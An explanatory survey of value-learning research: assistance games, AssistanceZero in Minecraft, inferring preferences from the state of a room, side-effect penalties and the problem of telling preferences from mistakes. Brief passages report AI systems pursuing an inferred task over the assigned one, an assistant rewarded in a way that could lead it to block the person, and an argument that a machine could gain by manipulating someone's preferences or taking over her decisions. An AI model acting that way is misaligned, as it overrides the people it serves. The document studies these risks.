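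Suppose a person and a robot are cooking together, and the robot doesn't know whether the person wants a sandwich or soup. She slices some bread. This shows that she wants a sandwich only if she would have started differently for soup, such as by slicing tomatoes. So to interpret what she did, the robot has to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Her best action also depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, point out that this leads to an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

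As the previous section explained, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues escaped this regress by treating the game as a problem for one planner. But at each step, that planner has to choose both a robot action and a complete rule for the human, such as "bread if she wants a sandwich, tomatoes if she wants soup". The number of combinations is

(human actions)^(number of goals) × (robot actions)

With two ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has three actions. That makes 27 combinations for two recipes and 2,187 for six.

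Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried the standard exact method on a kitchen like this. It took 4 seconds with two recipes and more than 6 minutes with three, and it ran out of memory with four. Their faster method uses the fact that the human knows which meal she wants. Once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each recipe directly, instead of trying every rule for choosing her actions. This method took 0.3 seconds with six recipes, and it also works if she is only Boltzmann-rational.

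In one solution, the robot starts with meat, which both meals need. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes her turn, but it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Preparing bread could have meant either meal. With this kind of signaling, the simulated pairs always cooked the right meal. Robots that used ordinary IRL got the meal wrong up to half the time.

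Even with the shortcut, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. Solving a game with realistic goals would require approximation.

### A house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house she is supposed to build. The assistant sees only the blocks and what she does, and the two can't talk. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (one of them air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant has over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away, whether the person or the assistant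 makes the change.

The researchers first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, but the assistant it trained built almost nothing. Suppose a spot should hold stone with probability p and otherwise stay empty. Placing stone there earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that stone belongs there. Early in training, the assistant is rarely that sure, so its blocks mostly lose points. The score also depends on the person's blocks, which makes it hard for the assistant to tell whether its own actions helped.

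To reduce this noise, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The assistant then built about 7% of the house. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from placing blocks.

### Searching with a guessed goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. The building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so it has to predict both. Its neural network reads the history of the game and produces four things:

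- how promising each of its own actions looks;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

To choose a move, the assistant simulates a promising action and draws a human action from its predictions. It calculates the expected reward by averaging over its guesses about the house, then adds both actions to the simulated history and runs the network again to update those guesses. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried, where it uses the estimate of future reward. It runs 100 of these simulations per move in training and 20 with real players. Because the simulated person's actions change the guesses, the assistant can find that waiting for her next block is better than placing one now.

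After each batch of practice games, the network's guesses about the house are compared with the real blueprint, which is available in simulation. This gives the network a direct way to learn to predict goals, while PPO had to learn prediction and action from the same noisy score. In 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
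|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage didn't come just from doing more computation during the game. It did need memory, because a version that couldn't remember earlier moves was no help.

### Choosing a human to practice with

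An assistant that trains in simulation also needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight models of how people build.

Two of the models maximized reward, one of them by approximating the Boltzmann formula, and both predicted real people's actions poorly. After five minutes they had finished over 95% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. Models that copied the recorded actions predicted people much better, but their small errors accumulated, and they completed at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The best compromise, piKL, starts from the copied behavior and searches for actions that earn more reward without departing too far from it. It finished 44% in five minutes and 91% in 20.

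The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models were the worst at helping the other simulated people. This is a concern for the whole approach because so many of its methods assume Boltzmann-rational humans. The Boltzmann formula may be adequate for predicting a choice between two roads but badly wrong about how someone builds a house.

### The unfinished roof

In one of the videos Laidlaw and colleagues published, a person starts building a roof and then moves on to another part of the house. The assistant works out the roof's structure from the part already there and continues building it. In another, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant starts breaking the others. It does this without a programmed rule for corrections. It treats the broken block as evidence about the blueprint, and its network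 had learned that a mistake in one part of a wall usually means the same mistake in the rest.

In the full study, 16 participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant that had learned by imitation. The order of the four conditions varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the human expert at 4.0 and the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

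The imitator was meant to represent how developers train language models. It first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games, and then to copy the expert assistant in the recorded sessions. But only nine of those sessions had an assistant, while AssistanceZero could train on millions of simulated moves. The lack of examples may therefore explain the poor rating as much as the method does. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they hope assistance games will replace, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation.

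### Learning together over many rounds

AssistanceZero works well in practice but comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference can change between rounds, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts. The assistant never sees the preference but, unlike the robot in the original game, it does see the reward, as if the human honestly rated every round.

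The players also have to develop a code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Blue could mean red, as long as both players use it that way. The researchers measure how well a pair learns by its assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

They set α to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, and prove that this regret grows at most roughly as T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies.

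The 63% comes from the maximum coverage problem in computer science. For example, if a person can send only ten signals, the assistant can use at most ten responses, so the pair should pick the ten that together suit as many of her possible preferences as they can. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the problem's known difficulty to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor for every assistance game, unless a widely held conjecture (RP ≠ NP) is false. Particular games may be much easier.

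The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. Her algorithm uses her past preferences to calculate good policies for both players, then plays her part. It rarely changes her policy, so the assistant has time to adapt. People probably don't choose hotels this way. For each of her actions, the assistant records which responses have worked well. The bound is also weak for short games. If each player has ten actions, and we ignore constants and logarithms, it isn't useful until about 100 million rounds, or 10,000 with the agreed code. The researchers think the dependence on the number of actions may be improvable.

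If preferences can react to earlier rounds, the guarantee fails. With 100 possible preferences and 99 signals, some fixed pair of policies would always have succeeded in at least 99% of rounds. But an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the players can limit them to succeeding in 50% of rounds. People don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, but an assistant's suggestions can change what they want next.

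### Settling the goal in one move

The other result of July 2026, a method by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, replaces the endless beliefs about beliefs with a short chain of imagined players. They tested it on the four-block shapes. Suppose, as before, that the robot is 75% sure the person wants an L, and that each of the next two blocks earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

1. The first imagined person ignores the robot, so either move will do if she wants the L.
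2. A naive robot assumes it is watching this person, so a block at the side leaves it only 40% sure of the other shape. It then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and with β = 1 it puts its own block at the side 40% of the time.
3. A second imagined person anticipates the naive robot. If she wants the L, a block on top is worth 1.76 on average and one at the side only 1.20, because the block on top removes the robot's doubt. If she wants the other shape, the side is worth 0.80 and the top −0.24.
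4. The real robot assumes it is watching the second person, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the other shape and completes it.

The naive robot has to be a little unreliable for this to work. If it always took its best action, it would finish the L whatever she did, so her two moves would be equally good.

The method is guaranteed to be optimal for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have a best move at the third step that no other goal shares, and the person must not give up any reward by making that move. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip game from the previous section fails the second condition, because the human gave up 0.02 in reward to teach. The Minecraft game can't meet the first, because it has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and only about 20,000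 actions.

The robot also becomes certain only if the person is perfectly reliable. If her β is 5, the same formulas give the other shape a probability of about 86% after she places a block at the side. If her β is 1, the probability is about 40%, and the robot builds the L after all. The test consisted of calculations like these for two shapes, over a range of starting probabilities and values of β, with no human participants.

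### Blueprints and real plans

The Minecraft players had a blueprint that never changed, but people building a real house or writing a report often work out what they want along the way. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which a person and a robot arm share control and the person's goal can change from moment to moment, perhaps from opening the oven to pouring coffee. There is no complete list of goals, so the robot must first figure out which are likely in the current scene.

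Its training data made that step much easier for AssistanceZero. The training and test houses were different but came from the same collection, so it could learn in advance what people's houses tend to look like. The experiments don't show what it would do for someone who wanted to build a ship, and it might keep trying to add parts of a house, such as a roof.

Laidlaw and colleagues also fitted the simulated builder to people doing the same task with the same controls. They suggest extending the method to chatbots, with messages as the moves and a language model playing the user. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers already train assistants with simulated users, most of them language models told to play a role, but nobody had systematically studied how the choice of simulator affects how well the assistant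 works with real people. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that instead retrains on recordings of its own users, though the company gives no figures for how much this helps.

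## The room with a vase: reading preferences from the state of the world

The building assistant in Minecraft could watch its player place every block. A household robot usually arrives after people have lived in a house for years, so it has missed nearly everything they did there, but it can still see the result. Shah and colleagues describe a robot that Alice sends to a purple door without mentioning the vase on the shortest route. If the robot considers only her instruction, it breaks the vase. But Alice has used the room for a long time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has taken care to avoid it.

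Evidence of this kind takes little human effort to collect. Shah's dissertation on the idea, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, points out that existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback to learn even simple tasks.

### Simulating the past

The robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it considers every history that could have led to the present state. For each candidate reward, it works out how likely each of those histories would have been, and adds up the results:

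P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(history | w)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, w is a candidate set of weights, and the sum runs over all histories that end in s₀. The robot calculates the probability of each history by multiplying the probabilities of its starting state, of each choice Alice makes (from the Boltzmann formula) and of each change that follows. Bayes' rule then turns the sums for each w into a posterior over w.

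Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and the vase was intact at the start. Each time, she could walk over the carpet, along the wall or through the spot where the vase stands, and all three routes are equally convenient. If she doesn't mind breaking the vase, she takes each route a third of the time. If she does mind, she takes the carpet and the wall 49% of the time each and blunders into the vase 2% of the time. Of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, 1,024 leave the vase intact. Together, these have a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, if she doesn't mind and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if she does. A robot that started at 50–50 and finds the vase intact is 98% sure that she minds.

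With many weights to fit, comparing candidates one by one is impractical. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), follows a gradient to the most probable set of weights. When actions have predictable outcomes, the gradient is the same as for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, except that an average over the histories that fit the present state replaces the recorded trips. In the example, with all weights at zero, the model predicts a broken vase 98% of the time. The histories that fit never include one, so the weight on broken vases goes down. But in those histories Alice also crosses the carpet five times on average, while the model predicts 3.3, so the first step wrongly gives carpets a positive weight. A similar error occurred in the researchers' own version of the room. It went away when the robot considered every possible starting position for Alice,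 because in many of the extra histories she didn't cross a carpet.

The researchers also tried sampling from the whole posterior, which would have allowed risk-averse planning like the Lavaland robot's, but sampling was slower and noisier.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, use effort to explain why the method works. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if people are careful, and most reward functions would give Alice no reason to take care. The vase would get dusty under most reward functions, so dust is poor evidence that she likes dusty vases.

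### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds. The robot was given an exact model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of features. In all but one of the tests, the written reward left something out. The robot added the reward it had inferred to the written one, and the researchers tuned the balance between the two.

They compared it with a literal robot, which followed only the written reward, and with two robots that were also penalized for changing things. One was penalized whenever the features differed from those it had found on arrival. The other used relative reachability, which penalizes a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

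| Room | Literal | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple picking | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

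The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any difference from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since a human preference about it wouldn't help explain the state of the room.

In the apple room, the written reward was zero everywhere. The robot found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and started picking them. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

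The battery room has a train that stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries behaves almost exactly like someone who wants the train to run. The written reward mentioned the train in the easy version but only the door in the hard version. In the hard version, the two penalized robots let the train stop because their penalties counted battery use as damage.

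RLSP failed in the last room, where the vase was on the robot's route but far from Alice's. If someone who didn't mind breaking this vase would hit it on 1% of crossings, and someone who did mind never would, then ten safe crossings raise the probability that Alice minds from 50% to only 53%. In the test, the robot learned a weight close to zero and broke the vase. Oddly, it avoided the vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because the inference then included starting points she hadn't used, and from some of those her shortest route would have gone through the vase.

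### Doing nothing as a default

If people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse. Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude that doing nothing is often, though not always, one of a robot's better options. Penalties for changing things seem attractive for the same reason, but they discourage good changes along with bad ones. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker.

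Researchers are still refining these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so a robot isn't penalized for staying idle or penalized repeatedly for the same action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that greatly change an agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. The paper's method adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Neither method infers from the state of the world which changes people would welcome.

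RLSP is biased toward the status quo. It assumes that Alice was aiming for the present state, so the reward it infers will probably rate that state highest. If her room is messy and she asks the robot to tidy it, the inferred reward conflicts with her instruction. Shah and colleagues regard adding the inferred reward to the written one as a stopgap. They also tried using the written reward as the starting guess for the inferred one, which worked about equally well. That isn't much more principled, because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, so her instruction will differ predictably from a reward that explains the room as it is.

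They suggest that the robot could ask her about such conflicts instead, though machines may need specific training to do so. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) extends the side-effect problem to AI agents that use software tools. It trained agents on examples of actions they must not take, but none of the versions learned to ask for clarification in test tasks with an ambiguous contact.

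Doing nothing also provides a standard for measuring harm. In Marklund and colleagues' earlier paper on catastrophe, a coding agent works on the software that runs an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility company still has a grid that works as well as it did before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, develop this into a scale. Their baseline value, V∅, is what people would get if nobody deployed the machine, and anything lower counts as harm. Breaking a vase is harmful by this standard but hardly a catastrophe, so they add the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the value of a future unrelated to what people want. In Minecraft, that could be a world of randomly chosen blocks where a city used to be. For any η between 0 and 1, a result V is η-catastrophic if

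V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In Marklund and colleagues' gridworld example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so a machine that scores 3.9 or less has destroyed at least half of the difference (η = 0.5). About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. Doing nothing is a good default partly because people carry on working. But the example assumes that people start close to what they want and keep moving toward it. The researchers expect the baseline to be higher than the orthogonal value in realistic cases too, though they acknowledge that one can contrive exceptions.

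### Running a simulated body backward

RLSP needs a complete model of how the world works and a list of every possible state, and neither is available for a real house. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, illustrate the difficulty of the real task with a robot cleaning a room. It may find a business card with gum stuck to it, which could be trash or could have sentimental value. It also has to decide whether clothes on the floor belong in the wash or in the closet.

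Their method replaces the list of histories with neural networks that estimate, from the present state, what the person has just done and what the state was before that. Repeating this step produces a plausible past. Another network, the feature encoder, learns to summarize each state as a set of numbers, so nobody has to write the features by hand. The algorithm then compares the features of the simulated past with those its current reward would lead to, and adjusts the reward.

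They tested this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robots with many joints. The algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state. One state in such a simulator can contain a lot of information about movement because it normally includes each joint's speed as well as its position.

The experiment shows that the inference isn't limited to tiny grids. But the state came from the best policy for the skill, so it really had been optimized. In a house, the robot would have to assume that someone had optimized the state. It would also have to learn how the house works while acting in it, since it can't learn that from a single look.

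### When the present state misleads

Some things are the way they are because nobody could change them. Suppose Alice has a cracked ceiling that she can't afford to repair. If the robot knows this, the crack is equally likely whatever she wants, and the formula correctly gives no update. If it thinks the repair would have been easy, it will conclude that she doesn't mind the crack. This is the same mistake as assuming that the shopper with the flashy peanuts had seen the cheaper packet.

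People also fail to notice things, but RLSP assumes that Alice can see the whole state of the room. A robot with good sensors might find mold behind a cupboard and infer that she doesn't mind it. This will happen more often the better the robot's sensors are compared with her eyes.

Many rooms also have more than one occupant. If one person wants the heating at 17 degrees and another wants it at 23, they may settle on 20, which neither of them likes, or the more stubborn one may win. RLSP would treat either setting as one person's choice. Shah and colleagues suggest modeling several people who have different tasks but all want certain things left alone, such as vases. This could help a robot tell each person's tasks from the household's shared rules, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about those rules.

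The robot must also estimate how long people have been acting. In the vase example, a robot that thinks Alice has crossed the room only once is 60% sure that she minds, instead of 98%. In the gridworld tests, the robot also did worse when it assumed too short a time. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumes Alice had 100 steps and she picked only two apples, it concludes that she can't want apples much. In the battery room, the only history that fitted 100 steps was one in which Alice waited until the 98th to replace the battery, which makes little sense under any reward.

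Even with these errors, the robot did about as well as if it had followed the written reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be true only in gridworlds, because real people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one. For example, a robot that arrives halfway through a kitchen renovation might conclude that the family prefers not to have a sink.

Finally, people value some things that they did nothing to bring about. They want oxygen in the air, but RLSP would not infer this preference because human action didn't put the oxygen there. Marklund and colleagues attribute the match between what people want and what the air contains to evolution, since humans evolved on a planet that already had oxygen. Shah and colleagues say that this gap matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems. A penalty for changing things has an advantage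 here, because it would discourage a machine from altering the atmosphere even if the machine had no evidence that people want oxygen.

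## The chess player's losing move: telling preferences from mistakes

A chess player moves her queen to a square where her opponent can take it, and she loses the game. She may have misjudged the position. She may have wanted to lose, perhaps because her opponent was her six-year-old nephew. Or she may not have cared who won and played the first move she thought of. A machine meant to help her should warn her about the queen if she misjudged the position and keep quiet if she was letting the boy win, but the move looks the same either way.

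Most of the methods described so far avoid this problem by assuming in advance how people make mistakes, usually with the Boltzmann formula. That formula treats mistakes as random, but real ones often follow a pattern. Suppose the player regularly overlooks knights that move backward, and loses her queen this way in three straight games. A machine initially assigns a 99% probability to her wanting to win. It assigns a 5% chance to such a queen loss in each game if she wants to win and 95% if she wants to lose, and it treats the games as independent. After the third queen loss, it assigns a 99% probability to her wanting to lose.

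### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two components. The reward, R, is what she wants. The planner, p, turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. If π is her actual policy, which gives the move she would make in every possible position, then a planner and a reward together explain her behavior when

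p(R) = π

Their imagined machine already knows π, so it can predict every move and would learn nothing from watching more games. It still doesn't know what she wants, because many pairs of planner and reward produce the same π. Three of them fit any policy at all:

- The fully rational pair. The reward is 1 for whichever move she would make in each position and 0 for every other move, and the planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. She wanted to lose the queen, and she has never made a mistake in her life.
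- The indifferent pair. The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is. She wants nothing and moves out of habit.
- The anti-rational pair. The reward is −1 for every move she would make and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the move with the lowest reward. She hates everything she does and does it anyway.

A machine acting on the first pair would help her lose queens, while one acting on the third would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

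Any reward fits the observed behavior if the planner can be anything, because a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward it can't rule out under which it loses at least half the maximum possible. To see why, suppose scores run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. If the machine's behavior scores x under one reward, it scores −x under the opposite reward. Under one of the two, it scores zero or less and so loses at least 1.

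This problem is worse than the ambiguity about rational drivers. Watching the same drivers on different maps can reduce that ambiguity, but π already covers every situation the player could face, so more observation wouldn't help here.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Scientists who have several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and prove that this preference doesn't help. The proof has three steps:

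1. Take any pair that fits. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into π. So no pair can be much simpler than π.
2. A few lines of code turn π into any of the three odd pairs. For the rational pair's reward, the code is "run π, and return 1 if the move matches and 0 if it doesn't". So none of the odd pairs is much more complex than π.
3. The odd pairs are therefore all close to the simplest pair there is.

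Suppose the shortest program for π is a million bits long and each of these extra instructions takes at most a thousand bits. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,000 bits, and the odd pairs need at most 1,001,000.

A similar trick produces the opposite of the correct reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R are the right pair, then −p and −R fit the person's behavior equally well, because the two minus signs cancel. The second pair takes barely longer to describe than the first, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

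The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that encodes the right pair as a single character, but they would have to know that pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that count running time as well as length, and reach much the same conclusion.

They don't prove that the right pair is more complex than the odd ones, but they give several reasons to think so. The right planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right planner has to reproduce those effects and count them as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and some reverse their judgment when they hear an argument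 for the other side. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one.

A serious objection to this part of the argument is that, although the right pair is complicated, so is π, and the right pair may be the shortest way to produce it. If a brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for the player's behavior may work by running that procedure on those goals. The odd pairs would then have to include the whole of the right pair, plus a few extra lines. Physics seems to work like this, since a few laws and a starting state are shorter than a list of everything that has ever happened, even though both fit the data.

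Even if the objection is correct, a machine would have to rely on a difference of a few lines in an enormous program, since the pair with two extra minus signs is almost as short. The brain may also not divide neatly into goals and a procedure. This ambiguity matters less in physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are usually equally useful, but two pairs that predict the same chess moves can lead a machine to do opposite things.

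### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", starting beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observed behavior could supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share some of these assumptions, since strangers watching the chess game would probably agree that losing the queen was a blunder, and they couldn't have learned that from behavior and a preference for simple explanations alone.

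A hand of poker shows what the missing information might be. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

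Someone who could read Alice's mind like a program would know which explanation was right. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it is below 50%. But the reader would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain aren't labeled. Watching Alice play other hands would also help, but only with assumptions about which of her wishes and habits stay the same between hands.

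The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine shows a woman manipulative ads and she buys the product. If she is rational, she now wants it. A different planner fits the purchase equally well and implies that her wishes are the same as before, and that the ads have made her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can have a reason to manipulate her even if it thinks the first reading is very unlikely. Say her life scores 0.6 out of 1, and the machine could give her a craving that is trivially easy to satisfy. Her life would then score 1 by her new preferences and 0.598 by her old ones. If the machine gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being the right ones to use, manipulating her is worth

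0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598 = 0.602

which is more than leaving her alone. If she was making mistakes to begin with, it could also gain by taking over her decisions and correcting them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey irrational people.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without the mathematics. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes all practical limits on data and computation, and he argues that it is still far from solved.

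Ordinary progress in AI won't necessarily solve the problem of telling preferences from mistakes. Engineers improve most models by making them more accurate, and Christiano expects AI to become good at predicting people. But a program that predicts a club player's moves perfectly plays only as well as she does. To play better for her, it must discard her mistakes, which requires a model of them. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Greater accuracy can't show whether the error model is right, because a wrong division into wishes and mistakes can predict behavior just as well as the right one.

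Studying the brain may not help either. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer to what the brain optimizes would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann have the same doubt about a more recent idea, that biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power. The idea could explain many mistakes, but it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

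Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving to a destination, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. The difference may be partly that observers already know what a driver or a chess player is normally trying to do, so they can recognize a blunder without inferring the goal from the person's actions.

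### A gym membership

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have tried to replace the Boltzmann formula either by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model from data.

One well-documented bias concerns time. The standard theory discounts a reward t steps away by γᵗ, but many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, by something closer to 1/(1 + kt). The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show what this can do with the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits +30, one step apart, and k is 1. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

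−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Such reversals never happen with exponential discounting, and it is the only kind of discounting that always avoids them.

Even with the reward and the discounting fixed, her behavior depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she won't exercise and never joins. Skalse and Abate don't try to settle which best describes real people.

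A machine that assumes consistent discounting will misread the naive person. When she pays for a membership and doesn't use it, the machine will conclude that she likes having memberships. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this kind of error in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Armstrong and Mindermann describe the paper as using Bayesian inference to identify biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. The machine starts with lists of candidate planners and candidate rewards, and updates the probability of each combination.

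But even a machine that knows exactly how she discounts can't always recover what she wants. Compare two possible rewards for the naive gym-goer:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Best plan with no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | +30 | Join and exercise |
| Likes memberships | +1 | −1 | 0 | Join and go home |

Both rewards make joining worth 1 to her at the start and exercising worth −1 once she has joined. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, then under either one she joins 73% of the time and, once she has joined, exercises 27% of the time. A machine built to correct her inconsistency would have to send her to the gym under one reward and leave her alone under the other, but it couldn't work out which reward is hers from her behavior at this gym, however long it observed her.

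Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. Suppose two ways of discounting give the next step different weights relative to the present. Then in nearly every environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps, for any reward there is another that produces the same behavior under the first way of discounting but different behavior under the second. So a machine watching someone who discounts hyperbolically generally can't work out what she would do if she were consistent.

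The theorem covers one environment at a time. In the example, offering her a cheap membership at a gym that has closed down would help. Someone who likes memberships would take it 73% of the time, and someone who wants to be fit would take it 27% of the time. Because there are only two candidate explanations, a few such offers would probably show which is right.

### Learning the mistakes from data

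Writing biases down one at a time is slow, since psychologists have described a great many. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. Their method uses a planner with many adjustable parameters and relies on one of two assumptions. The first is that people are close to Boltzmann-rational, so the method starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior of someone with systematic biases. The second is that the true reward is known for some tasks, so the machine can learn the planner from those and use it to infer the reward in others. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work a promising first try.

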